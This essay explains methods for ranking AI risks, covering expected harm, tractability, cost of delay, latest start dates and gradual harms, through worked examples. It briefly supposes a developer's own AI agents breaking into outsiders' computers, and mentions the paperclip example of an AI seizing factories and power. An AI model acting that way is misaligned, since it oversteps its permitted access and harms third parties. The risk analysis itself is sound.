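# How to prioritise AI risks by urgency and by the developer's degree of responsibility for them

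## The choice between risks when safety effort is limited

AI risk prioritisation means deciding which possible harms from artificial intelligence to work on first. AI developers, governments and the foundations that fund safety research all have to do this because their safety effort, meaning the staff, money, computing power and management attention that go into reducing risk, is limited. Most methods rank risks by how likely they are and how bad they would be. Two other considerations, urgency and contribution, often favour a different ranking. Urgency is how much a party loses by acting on a risk later instead of now, and contribution is the part that the party's own actions played in bringing the risk about.

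Effort that goes into one risk is unavailable for others. A security engineer who works for a month on hardening servers against intruders cannot use that month to check whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Tests of a model's hacking skill run on chips that other tests also need, and the executives who decide on a release can read only so many risk assessments beforehand. There are also many risks to choose from. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications and sorted them into 24 categories. The average classification covered about 8 of the 24, and none covered them all.

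A developer also cannot avoid the choice by trying to remove every risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) considers that aim counterproductive, since some failures will happen regardless. According to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of its AI guidance, unrealistic expectations may lead organisations to waste scarce resources.

### Expected harm and harm averted

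Likelihood is the chance that a harm happens within a stated period. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, regardless of when. Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity, so a 10% chance of losing $1 billion is an expected harm of $100 million. If a risk has several possible outcomes, its expected harm is the sum of each outcome's likelihood times its severity. NIST also defines risk in terms of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences.

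The sum only works if severity is in real units, and surveys often use a scale instead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 specialists spread 100 points of probability across five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for each risk they knew well. Three categories tied for the highest average, at 3.49, but the experts gave them different chances of catastrophe within five years: 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 16.6% for racing between developers or states, and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

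Two risks with the same average harm level can have very different expected harm, because the levels rise steeply. On the study's financial scale, a "substantial" harm (level 3) runs from $1 million to $100 million, a "severe" one (level 4) from $100 million to $10 billion, and a catastrophic one (level 5) starts at $100 billion. Suppose one risk has an 80% chance of substantial harm and a 20% chance of catastrophe, while another has a 60% chance of substantial harm and a 40% chance of severe harm. Both average 3.4, but the expected loss is at least $20 billion for the first and at most about $4.1 billion for the second.

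Even in the right units, expected harm only measures the size of a problem. A developer deciding where to put its next engineer needs to know the harm averted by one more unit of effort: the expected harm without that unit, minus the expected harm with it. The larger risk need not come out ahead. With invented numbers:

- Theft of the developer's model: 10% × $1 billion = $100 million. One more engineer for a year cuts the chance to 9.9% and averts $1 million.
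- Fraud with cloned voices: 50% × $40 million = $20 million. One more engineer for a year cuts the chance to 40% and averts $4 million.

Theft is five times the larger risk, and the engineer does four times as much good on fraud.

One safeguard may address several risks. Saeri and colleagues give the examples of alignment techniques (methods for making a model act as its designers intend), protection of a model's stored parameters against theft, and filters on a model's inputs and outputs. A developer that ranks risks one at a time will undervalue such safeguards unless it counts the harm each one averts across all the risks on its list.

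### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Harm averted is hard to estimate directly, so people often break it into parts, usually importance, tractability and neglectedness. The scheme began at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving as a way to compare whole causes. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, presents a quantitative version in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* and calls the first two parts "scale" and "solvability".

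- Importance is the good that would follow from solving the whole problem.
- Tractability is the share of the problem that a doubling of present effort would solve.
- Neglectedness is how little effort the problem receives now, which fixes the percentage that one more person adds.

80,000 Hours chose the definitions so that the units cancel when the three are multiplied:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort ÷ extra person)

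The engineer's choice fits this form. Suppose that 50 people already work on theft and that doubling their number would remove half the risk, while 2 people work on voice fraud and doubling their number would remove 40% of it. If results are proportional to added effort, one more person averts $100 million × 0.5 × 2% = $1 million on theft and $20 million × 0.4 × 50% = $4 million on fraud. These totals match the earlier ones. Fraud comes out ahead because far fewer people work on it, since the two risks are about equally tractable. If importance and tractability stay the same, an extra person averts $1 million on either risk once eight people work on fraud, and after that theft is the better choice.

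A problem can be huge and neglected but still a poor choice to work on if it is too hard to solve. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which accounts for almost two-thirds of the world's ill health. Very few institutes study its causes, but many scientists believe it is very hard to solve. 80,000 Hours also admits that anyone with a motive can make a problem look more pressing by changing how it is defined, since a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to rank above a broad one. A safety team could do this to justify working on its favourite project.

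The scheme probably suits a donor comparing fields better than a developer dividing up its own staff. It assumes diminishing returns, where the first people in a field take the best opportunities and later ones find less to do. 80,000 Hours thinks diminishing returns are normal for whole problem areas but expects increasing returns to be more common inside organisations. For example, a round-the-clock watch over running AI systems may prevent little harm until the team is large enough to cover the nights. Neglect is also a reason to work on a problem only if others have stayed away for bad reasons. And counting everyone who works on a problem can mislead a developer about its own products, because outside researchers may lack the access to fix them.

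### The likelihood-and-impact method

Risk-management standards, as people usually read them, suggest a simpler approach. An organisation lists its risks, estimates the likelihood and impact (severity) of each, and starts with the highest-ranked. The best-known such guidance for AI is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is voluntary and now under revision. NIST asks organisations to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact and to begin measurement with the most significant risks. For treating risks, it names three criteria: "impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods". The last criterion allows organisations to consider tractability, but NIST gives no formula for weighing it against the other two.

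ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers risks of every kind and lets each organisation set its own criteria (ISO, 2018). It lists likelihood and consequences among several factors to analyse, and recommends choosing treatments by balancing their benefits against cost and effort, which is close to choosing them by harm averted per unit of effort. Saeri and colleagues describe the standard more strictly, as advice to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. That rule ignores how much harm additional effort would avert. In the example above, it would assign five-sixths of the staff to theft, whatever the next person could achieve there.

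The method does have the practical advantage that nobody has to forecast how well a safeguard will work. The Delphi study, a large application of the method, shows the drawback of leaving that forecast out. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each risk was, and they describe the resulting order as one of "perceived danger". The closest they came to estimating harm averted was a second round of estimates for a world in which companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. In that world, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for both racing and dangerous capabilities, to 7% and 12% respectively. But the researchers could not tell whether the larger falls reflected better safeguards or just higher starting points. The scenario also had no budget, so the figures show the benefit of those efforts but not what they would cost.

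There is also reason to be cautious about the levels themselves, because the panel consisted of AI risk specialists with no track record in forecasting. Saeri and colleagues note that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do.

### What likelihood and impact leave out

Likelihood and severity ratings don't show when a harm is expected to occur. The Delphi panel judged a single window from late 2025 to late 2030, so a harm expected in 2026 counted the same as one expected in 2029, and a harm that would first appear in 2032 was not counted. ISO lists "time-related factors" but gives no rule for using them. NIST considers imminence only as a reason to halt development and deployment, which it says should stop until the organisation can manage the risk if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophic risk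 is present. It does not use imminence to rank risks that don't meet these conditions. Slattery and colleagues code risks by "timing", but only by whether they occur before or after an AI system is deployed.

Dates matter because the same work may avert less harm if it starts later. If two safeguards would each avert $4 million in harm today, but only one would still work next year, the other should come first. The additional harm that results from waiting is the cost of delay.

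The usual methods also take no account of how much an organisation contributed to a harm. ISO tells an organisation to identify risks "whether or not their sources are under its control", and gives the source no special weight afterwards. NIST addresses the AI systems that an organisation itself develops or deploys, so it includes harm from the organisation's own product and excludes harm from a rival's, with no degrees between. Slattery and colleagues classify the "entity" behind a risk as either a human or an AI system, which does not separate one company from another. The bonus that 80,000 Hours allows for personal fit depends on who is good at the work, whatever their part in the problem.

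Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate responsibility for 24 risks, and developers of general-purpose AI received a median of 4 or 5 out of 5 on nearly all of them. That rating is of limited use to a single developer because it covers developers as a class and combines obligation to act, capability to act, and causal influence on the harm into one number. A score of 5 could mean that developers caused the problem or only that they are best placed to fix it.

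A calculation of expected harm can leave out both when a harm would occur and how much the developer would contribute to it. Timing affects how much of the harm a given effort can avert, so a fuller calculation could include it. The developer's contribution does not by itself change the amount of harm, so giving it weight requires a moral or legal argument.

### Four illustrative risks

Four hypothetical risks, labelled A to D, differ in how urgent they are and in how responsible the developer is for them. Each is described from the point of view of one developer with an AI assistant on the market.

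In risk A, the developer's own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by writing and running code) break into outsiders' computers. In risk B, criminals attack a company using another developer's open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download and run. In risk C, some users become emotionally dependent on the developer's assistant, relying on it in place of other people a little more with each conversation. In risk D, workers across the economy lose bargaining power as employers find they can automate more of what those workers do.

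A and B are acute risks, which would cause harm in one event or over a short time. C and D are accumulating harms, in which many small effects add up over months or years.

| Risk | How the harm arrives | Developer's contribution | Nearest category in Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Own agents break into outside systems | Acute | Large | AI pursuing its own goals; AI possessing dangerous capabilities |
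| B. Attack with another developer's open-weight model | Acute | None, or close to it | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |
| C. Emotional dependence on own assistant | Accumulating | Large | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| D. Workers lose bargaining power to automation | Accumulating | Small: one supplier among many | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality |

A and B could do the same damage to the same victim, so any difference in their priority must come largely from the developer's contribution. A and C both come from the developer's own products and differ mainly in how the harm arrives. In real cases, severity and tractability vary too.

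The published rankings give only a rough idea of where the four would stand. The Delphi panel gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance of catastrophe, but that figure covers attacks made with any developer's model, so it is not an estimate for B. The panel gave inequality and unemployment, the category nearest to D, an 11% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic mitigations. Overreliance, the category nearest to C, came 20th of 24 by severity but 8th when all the experts named their three greatest concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have weighed concerns that the severity scale misses, or that risks outside their own field may have stood out. They add that security harms may be easier to picture at each level of the scale than gradual social change, which would push slow harms down the list. A developer that followed only the severity ranking would put C near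 the bottom, even though its own product causes the harm.

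## What makes a risk urgent

People call a risk urgent for at least five reasons:

- The harm is near. Criminals have said that they will attack a company's servers next month.
- The harm would arrive fast. An AI agent that got into a hospital's network could shut it down within minutes.
- The harm would come without smaller warnings. The first accident could be a disaster, with no minor accidents before it to learn from.
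- The chance to prevent the harm is closing. Chip makers settle the design of their next generation this year, and a safety feature that misses the deadline has to wait for the one after.
- Nobody could undo the harm. A developer that has published a model's parameters cannot recall the copies.

A risk can have one of these features without being urgent. The ageing Sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable, and nobody could undo that, but humanity loses nothing by leaving the problem for another century. A developer choosing this week's work needs to know what it would lose by waiting until next week, and the five features matter only as far as they affect that loss.

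### Cost of delay

The harm caused by delay is the harm averted by acting now minus the harm averted by the same effort made later. Suppose a security team knows of an attack due next month that a one-day patch would stop. The patch averts $5 million in expected harm whether the team installs it today or next week, so a week's delay causes no harm.

The team also knows of a threat five years away. The safeguard against it takes four years to build, and the companies that would build it will either agree to do so this year or drop the idea. If they vote on Friday and preparing for the vote would take the team all week, helping now averts, say, $3 million in expected harm and helping next week averts none, so the cost of delay is $3 million. The team should prepare for the vote first and install the patch next week, even though the attack is nearer and the patch averts more harm.

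The reasoning is general. Take two tasks of equal length, X and Y, and a team that will do one now and the other later. Doing X first averts X(now) + Y(later), and doing Y first averts Y(now) + X(later). X should come first if

X(now) − X(later) > Y(now) − Y(later)

which is to say, if X has the higher cost of delay. A contributor to *Should we consider urgency as a factor of cause*, a thread on a forum for effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), gives a simple example. One button produces 1 unit of good and works only this year. Another produces 2 units and works this year or next. You can press one button a year, and each button only once. Starting with the more valuable button yields 2 units in total, and starting with the less valuable one yields 3.

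If tasks differ in length, it may be better to do a short one first even when each week of delay to it costs less. Suppose one task takes four weeks and costs $200,000 for each week it is delayed, while another takes one week and costs $100,000 for each week it is delayed. Doing the long task first delays the short one by four weeks, which costs $400,000, whereas doing the short task first delays the long one by only a week, which costs $200,000.

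Cost of delay only determines the order of tasks that the team will eventually do. If the security team could do only one of its two jobs, it should choose the patch, because $5 million is more than $3 million. The calculation also gives no extra weight to people who are already suffering, and whether they have a stronger moral claim than future victims is a separate question.

### The latest start date

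For a harm with an expected date, a planner can work backwards:

latest start date = date of harm − lead time

Lead time is the time needed to get a safeguard working. If the harm would come in October 2031 and the safeguard takes four years, work must begin by October 2027, so a harm five years away leaves only one year of slack. The deadline can be even earlier if an opportunity to act is about to close, as it was for the security team because of Friday's vote.

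More money does not always shorten the lead time. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares some research to building a skyscraper, where each storey must be built before work on the next can begin. He calls this "serial depth". He was less sure of it than of anything else in the essay, because the business examples he knew involved a couple of years at most.

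Some harms are already under way and have no single date to count back from. Porter (2024), in *Enacted appreciation and the meta-normative structure of urgency*, describes a patient with progressive nerve damage. A drug would probably halt the damage, but it takes four to ten days to work. Testing whether the drug is suitable would take another day, and more of the damage becomes irreversible each day. Judged by cost of delay, the doctor should run the test only if the result is worth more than the nerve function lost in a day.

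Porter would object to that sum, because he thinks certainty and working nerves can't be measured on a common scale. He also thinks a consideration is urgent because it forbids further deliberation, not because a deadline is near, so a person can go wrong by doing the right thing too slowly. A developer dividing up its staff still has to compare unlike things, and Porter's account doesn't help it choose which of two urgent jobs to start. But he is right that deliberation takes time. A company that spends a month ranking its risks delays its work on all of them by a month.

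The nerve damage also shows why irreversibility makes a risk more urgent. If a billing error overcharges customers for another week, the company can refund them later with little harm done, but it can't restore nerve function lost during a week's delay. UN guidance on business and human rights likewise gives priority to harms that a delayed response would make impossible to remedy.

### Speed of onset and warning time

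A party can reasonably wait for signs of trouble if they would appear early enough to put a safeguard in place. If the safeguard takes a year, signs that appear two years before the harm leave enough time, but with only two weeks' warning, work has to start before the signs appear. Harms that happen fast or without smaller warnings leave little time to react. Neither feature determines when work must start, though, because a sudden harm that could not happen before 2050 still leaves plenty of time for a two-year safeguard.

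A break-in by the developer's own agents (risk A) could take minutes, but a reliable way to detect and stop such agents could take months to build, so the developer needs one before the first break-in. Emotional dependence on the assistant (risk C) grows over many conversations, so a developer that measured it could notice and respond, although harm would accumulate in the meantime.

Corporate risk managers score a similar property, which they call "speed of onset" or "risk velocity". Curtis and Carey (2012) define it as the time between an event and its first effects on the company, in *Risk Assessment in Practice*, a guide for COSO, which is a body sponsored by five US accounting and finance associations. On the guide's sample scale, an instantaneous onset with little or no warning scores 5, an onset over days or a few weeks scores 4, a few months scores 3, several months scores 2, and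 a year or more scores 1.

Companies usually rank their risks by impact and likelihood first, then review the order in light of speed and other factors. One imaginary company rates supply chain disruption at 4.8 for impact and 3.7 for likelihood, and the arrival of substitute products at 4.5 and 3.6. These ratings are close, but disruption scores 4 for speed and substitutes score 1. Curtis and Carey don't put speed into a formula. They warn that such ratings are only labels and unsuitable for arithmetic, although some companies multiply them anyway.

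Wolters Kluwer (2021), a supplier of business software, multiplies a risk's likelihood by its severity and then adds points for speed. A risk with a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 4 starts at 16, then gains 3 points if it would take effect within hours or days, 2 for days to weeks and 1 for weeks to months. The fastest risk gains only two points more than the slowest, so speed can reorder only risks that already had similar scores. The company also reports that experts disagree about whether to score speed, since doing so complicates the process.

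Velocity can also mean two things. *Risk velocity*, from another software vendor, Protecht, separates the time until an event occurs from the time it takes to move from cause to impact. An estimate of the chance that an event will happen in the next year already partly covers the time until it occurs, so scoring that time separately could count it twice.

None of these scales accounts for how long a safeguard takes to set up. On Curtis and Carey's scale, agents breaking into outside systems would score 5, while emotional dependence and the loss of workers' bargaining power (risk D) would score 1, even if the remedies for those two took ten years. The guide rates a company's preparedness separately, under "vulnerability", and recommends speed of onset mainly for planning responses, which is sensible. Using speed of onset to decide which work to start first would move slow harms down the list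 for a reason that has little to do with how much damage a delay would do.

### Risks with no expected date

Some disasters are about as likely this year as next. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of at least one disaster in t years is

1 − (1 − p)^t

Suppose a safeguard would remove such a risk entirely. If the risk is 10% a year, delaying the safeguard by two years leaves a 1 − 0.9² = 19% chance of disaster during the delay. If the risk is 1% a year, that chance is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. If the safeguard only halved the 10% risk, the chance of disaster over the two years would be 9.75% with it and 19% without it, so the delay would add about 9 percentage points.

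Delay can cost more for a less likely risk if the disaster would be larger. Waiting two years adds about $9.5 million in expected harm for a 10% annual risk of a $50 million disaster, and about $20 million for a 1% annual risk of a $1 billion disaster. Neither case has a latest start date, because every month of waiting adds to the expected harm.

In an interview with Ord for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, Andy Fitch contrasts "state risks", which people should deal with as fast as possible, with "transition risks", which they should manage with care. A state risk lasts as long as some condition does, such as the risk of an asteroid strike while the Earth has no defence against one. A transition risk comes from moving from one condition to another, such as by introducing a powerful new technology. The yearly formula suits state risks, but postponing a transition does not add exposure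 in the same way and may give people time to prepare.

An average over a long period can also hide when the danger is greatest. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at one in six, according to the review of *The Precipice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Spread evenly, that is about 0.18% a year, or roughly 0.4% over a two-year delay. But Ord told Fitch that he expects new risks to arise faster and faster as human power grows. The chance of catastrophe during a two-year delay could be far higher than 0.4% if the delay fell in a dangerous period.

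### Soon, sudden and sharp

Existential risks are those that could permanently destroy humanity's potential. In chapter 6 of *The Precipice* (2020), his book on these risks, Ord suggests giving priority to those that are "soon, sudden, and sharp". *Should we consider urgency as a factor of cause* quotes his reasons for prioritising risks that are soon. Later risks "can be dealt with later", and more people and money will probably go into reducing them as humanity grows more powerful and more aware of the danger. People can also see more clearly what to do about a risk that is close, so early work on a distant one is more likely to be misdirected.

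The argument for the other two is about how people react. A sudden risk, such as a fast-spreading pandemic, is more likely to catch governments off guard than a slow one like climate change. A sharp risk is unlikely to be preceded by "warning shots", meaning smaller disasters that would prompt people to act.

Ord's three words cover nearness, speed and lack of warning, but not irreversibility. This hardly matters for his purposes, because every existential catastrophe is irreversible. As he told Fitch, humanity therefore cannot learn to prevent them by trial and error. But only some of the harms a developer must consider are beyond repair, so it needs to consider irreversibility separately.

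The heuristic also leaves out lead time, which is how long a safeguard takes to put in place. It would put the attack due next month ahead of the threat five years away, which is the wrong order for the security team's work this week. Ranking threats by how soon they will arrive works well when their safeguards take about equally long, but badly when one takes a day and the other takes four years.

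A contributor to the same thread sees no natural way to add urgency as a fourth factor, alongside importance, tractability and neglectedness, without making the units inconsistent. One suggestion in another forum discussion, *How to factor urgency when comparing problems*, is that neglectedness should count the resources that others will spend on a problem later. That works for problems that will attract help in time. It works less well when an opportunity closes, because effort after the deadline achieves nothing. Another proposal in that discussion is to let importance and tractability change over time. If a planner estimates the good that a unit of effort would do now and the good it would do next year, the difference is how much good is lost by waiting.

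### Why uncertain dates favour some early work

Delaying work on a risk can do more good than starting now. Ord argued in 2014 that people are "nearsighted" about distant threats. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that the danger came from something else, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that research on specific risks in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later. If work now averts $1 million in harm and the same work later averts $10 million, waiting averts an extra $9 million.

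Other work, such as changing the direction of a field or training and recruiting people, helps more the sooner it happens. Ord suggested that an early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later. He advised spending the next decade mainly on tasks of this kind and leaving most research on specific risks to the decades after. He allowed for some early research, for example to find out whether a risk was credible.

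That advice depended on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a group of leading researchers. Ord took this to mean that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. The decade he had in mind ended in 2024, and recruiting students is a poor way to prepare for a danger that might arrive in two or three years.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) asked what follows if nobody knows which forecast is right. His main point is that only people working now can help in the scenarios where AI comes early. Many others will be able to work on the later scenarios, so one more person working on those adds less.

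The model compares two problems. S is making AI safe if human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and L is making it safe if it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. Nobody knows how hard either problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. In that situation, Cotton-Barratt argues, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of success. One more researcher-year therefore helps in proportion to how much it increases the total: by 1% if the problem will receive 100 researcher-years, and by 0.1% if it will receive 1,000. This gives

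value of work on S ÷ value of work on L = [p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [n(S) ÷ n(L)] × [r(L) ÷ r(S)]

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how useful present work on it would be, and r is the total work it will receive before anyone needs the answer.

Cotton-Barratt got the figures by asking colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Their median estimates were that S was 0.22 times as likely as L, that present work on S was 1.5 times as useful, and that L would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on S, the earlier and less likely scenario, was worth about three times as much as extra work on L.

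That model assumes that work done today doesn't attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt built a second model on the opposite assumption, in which work on each problem keeps growing exponentially and a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost when the answer is needed. The relevant total is then the work done so far. The median estimate was that L had received three times as much work as S, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. On this model, work on the later scenario is worth about one and a half times as much as work on the earlier one.

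He expected the truth to lie between the two outputs and hesitated to take either at face value. Most of the inputs had only five estimates, which varied widely. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate for every term and 153 with the highest. The case for some early work is stronger than any of these numbers, because it depends only on diminishing returns and the expectation that later scenarios will receive more effort. It supports dividing effort between the scenarios rather than abandoning the later ones.

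### When the forecast moves

The same uncertainty affects latest start dates. If a developer will accept only a 10% chance that a safeguard is too late, it has to count back from the date by which it thinks the harm has a 10% chance of arriving. Counting back from the median date would give the safeguard a 50% chance of being too late.

A median forecast can be decades later than an early but plausible one. Ord told Fitch about a 2016 survey that asked more than 300 machine-learning researchers when AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, they gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. Work on a safeguard that takes ten years to develop could wait until 2051 if planned around the 50% date, but should have started in 2015, a year before the survey, if planned around the 10% date.

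New evidence can suddenly eliminate the time a developer has to spare. Suppose that in January 2026 a developer sees a 10% chance that its models will have some dangerous capability by January 2030. The safeguard takes three years, so the latest start date is January 2027. In October 2026, after a model does better than expected in tests, the developer moves its 10% date forward by a year, to January 2029. The latest start date is now January 2026, so a developer that thought it had three months left to start is already nine months late.

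If the developer starts at once, the safeguard will be ready in October 2029. It can look for a faster version or use a weaker one for the first nine months. It can also delay the release of its own model, which would delay break-ins by its own agents (risk A) but not attacks with another developer's model (risk B), because the other developer decides when to release that model.

### Guessed dates and inflated claims

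All these calculations need dates, and the dates may be little better than guesses. *A Critique of The Precipice*, which four participants in an effective-altruism training exercise wrote about Ord's chapter 6, argues that there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead. Existential risks are even harder to forecast, since they have never happened and forecasters get little feedback on their accuracy. The four participants disagreed about whether rough probabilities are better than none.

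This is a serious problem for anyone who claims that work must start by 2046, but less so for choices about the next few months, where a rough range is often enough. For example, a patch that takes one day to make can wait a week whether the attack comes in three weeks or in eight. Leaving dates out is also a guess, because it treats every harm as equally close.

When the range of possible dates is very wide, a planner can favour work that would be useful on any of them. *A Critique of The Precipice* recommends resilience, for example in food, water and medicine supplies. Ord made a similar case in 2014 for money, influence and other resources that people can redirect later. His more recent essay, *Broad Timelines*, argues that because nobody knows when AI will transform the world, the uncertainty should shape the whole portfolio of work.

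Uncertainty may also lead people to prepare too little for scenarios that could happen early. Cotton-Barratt points out that if a scenario has a 1% chance of happening soon, preparing for it will look like a waste of time in hindsight in most of the other 99% of cases. Few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably make them look foolish. A safety team whose managers judge it by results has the same incentive to neglect unlikely early scenarios.

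Another worry is that anyone can call a favourite project urgent. *A Critique of The Precipice* found that Ord's chapter compares risks in several ways but gives no rule for combining them. In its example, one person puts AI first because it has the highest probability and would give no warning shots, while another puts nuclear war first because it could come sooner and would leave humanity more exposed to other risks. Without a rule, they can't settle the disagreement, and lobbyists could pick whichever feature favours their clients.

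The two can be compared by their cost of delay, meaning the harm that a year's wait would fail to avert. This measure also exposes some empty claims of urgency. As Porter notes, a narrowing opportunity is not in itself a reason to do anything. A salesman's "last chance to buy" may be true without giving anyone a reason to buy. Likewise, losing the chance to build a safeguard does no harm if the safeguard would avert none.

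A determined advocate can still exaggerate the estimates. The developer can partly guard against this by asking each team to write down which safeguard it wants to start, how long the work will take and how much harm a three-month delay would cause. Some projects will have to wait anyway, and the developer can then check whether the harm was as large as the teams predicted. This check is of little use for rare disasters, because three months would probably pass without one even if the risk was as high as the team said.

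## Harms that build up slowly

Emotional dependence on an assistant (risk C) and workers' loss of bargaining power (risk D) would build up over years, with no clear date for a developer to count back from. Some researchers think slow harms from AI could add up to an existential catastrophe.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The standard example is a superintelligent machine that seizes the world's factories and power supplies to pursue its goal of making paperclips. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate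 change, where each greenhouse gas emission seems minor.

Her argument depends on resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb a shock and keep working. Suppose a cyberattack cuts off a country's electricity for a week. If people believe official announcements and have some savings, most of them will stay at home and wait. But there could be riots if people no longer believe anything after years of faked videos, and many have already lost their jobs to automation.

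Kasirzadeh's scenario, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, faked material has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals can break in through household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, distrust makes order harder to restore, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

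The scenario shows how such harms could combine, but Kasirzadeh gives it no probability. It is also a poor test of her claim about resilience, because an attack on three continents' power grids might overwhelm a healthy society too. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its chance of recovery. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed by disrupting economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but not that a collapse would be permanent.

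### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence without a sudden catastrophe at the end. Economies, cultures and states serve people's interests as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter even more that none of these systems can run without people.

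Companies pay workers because they need their labour, and workers spend their wages on things they want. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems do most work better and more cheaply, wages shrink, and people have less say over what the economy produces.

States also depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines would be in a similar position. Cultural ideas that ruined the communities holding them used to die out with those communities, but AI could keep such ideas in circulation whatever happened to the people. AI systems can also offer unlimited affection and patience, so people may come to need one another less.

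Losses in one area can cause losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend that money lobbying against rules that would protect workers. Remedies can also backfire. If the state pays an income to everyone AI has put out of work, those people come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. None of this requires an AI system to seek power or disobey its owner, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent it.

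People might also feel better off for much of the decline. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model of automation in which wages rise at first, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. Anyone who judged risk D by wages alone would think things were improving until quite late.

The argument is about incentives, and its conclusion depends on AI replacing people in nearly all mental work. Earlier automation did not do that, which is why labour's share of income held steady. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, so even a developer that accepts the argument would struggle to say what the next engineer it hires should do about it.

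### A worked example

A small model shows why slow harms are easy to misjudge. Imagine a town where people increasingly talk to chatbots instead of one another, and count the social contact they have lost in units. Each year they lose another 10 units and regain a tenth of what they had already lost:

lost contact next year = 0.9 × lost contact this year + 10

Once the total passes 60, the clubs and cafés where people used to meet close for good. Starting from zero, the total grows as follows:

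| End of year | Lost contact | Rise during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 27.1 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 34.4 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 41.0 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 46.9 | 5.9 |
| 7 | 52.2 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 57.0 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 61.3 | 4.3 |

The town crosses the line in year nine. If the chatbot's developer halves the yearly loss to 5 units at the end of year eight, the total falls to 56.3 a year later and then drifts down towards 50, so the clubs stay open. Halving the loss at the end of year one would also keep them open, but waiting until the end of year nine would be too late. The total would drop back below 60 in year eleven, after the clubs had gone.

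Suppose the closures would do $500 million of damage. If only that damage counts, waiting another year costs nothing at the end of any of the first seven years, but costs $500 million at the end of the eighth.

### The trap of repeated postponement

A developer that reviews its priorities once a year can go badly wrong even though each decision looks sensible. Suppose it can start one project a year, and each year brings a new security flaw that would do $2 million of damage if left for twelve months. At each of the first seven reviews, the flaw has the higher cost of delay, so it goes first. That order is right if the developer turns to the slow harm at the eighth review, but it will do so only if it knows where the threshold is. The yearly figures give little sign of this. The total rises by less each year, with the smallest rise in the table coming in the year the clubs close, so a manager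 who watches the trend will think the problem is easing.

The right time to act is even easier to miss if the safeguard takes time to build. If it takes three years, work has to start by the end of year five, when the total is only 41. That year's review is the only one at which waiting another year makes a difference, because at earlier reviews there is still time to wait, and at later ones the safeguard would not be ready before the closures.

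Cost of delay is also the wrong guide to work that might never get done. If a new emergency takes priority every year, no one ever works on the slow harm, and the town suffers the full $500 million of damage.

A developer can avoid starting too late by setting in advance the level of harm at which work must begin. If the safeguard takes three years to build, a trigger of 40 units would start the project just in time, and a trigger of 30 would leave a year to spare.

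Delay is also rarely as harmless as it is in the model, because people miss their friends long before any club closes. Postponing the safeguard by a year adds 5 lost units, which fade by a tenth a year and so add up to 50 unit-years. If each lost unit does $100,000 of harm a year, the delay does $5 million of harm. That is more than the security flaw would cost, so the slow harm should take priority at the first review.

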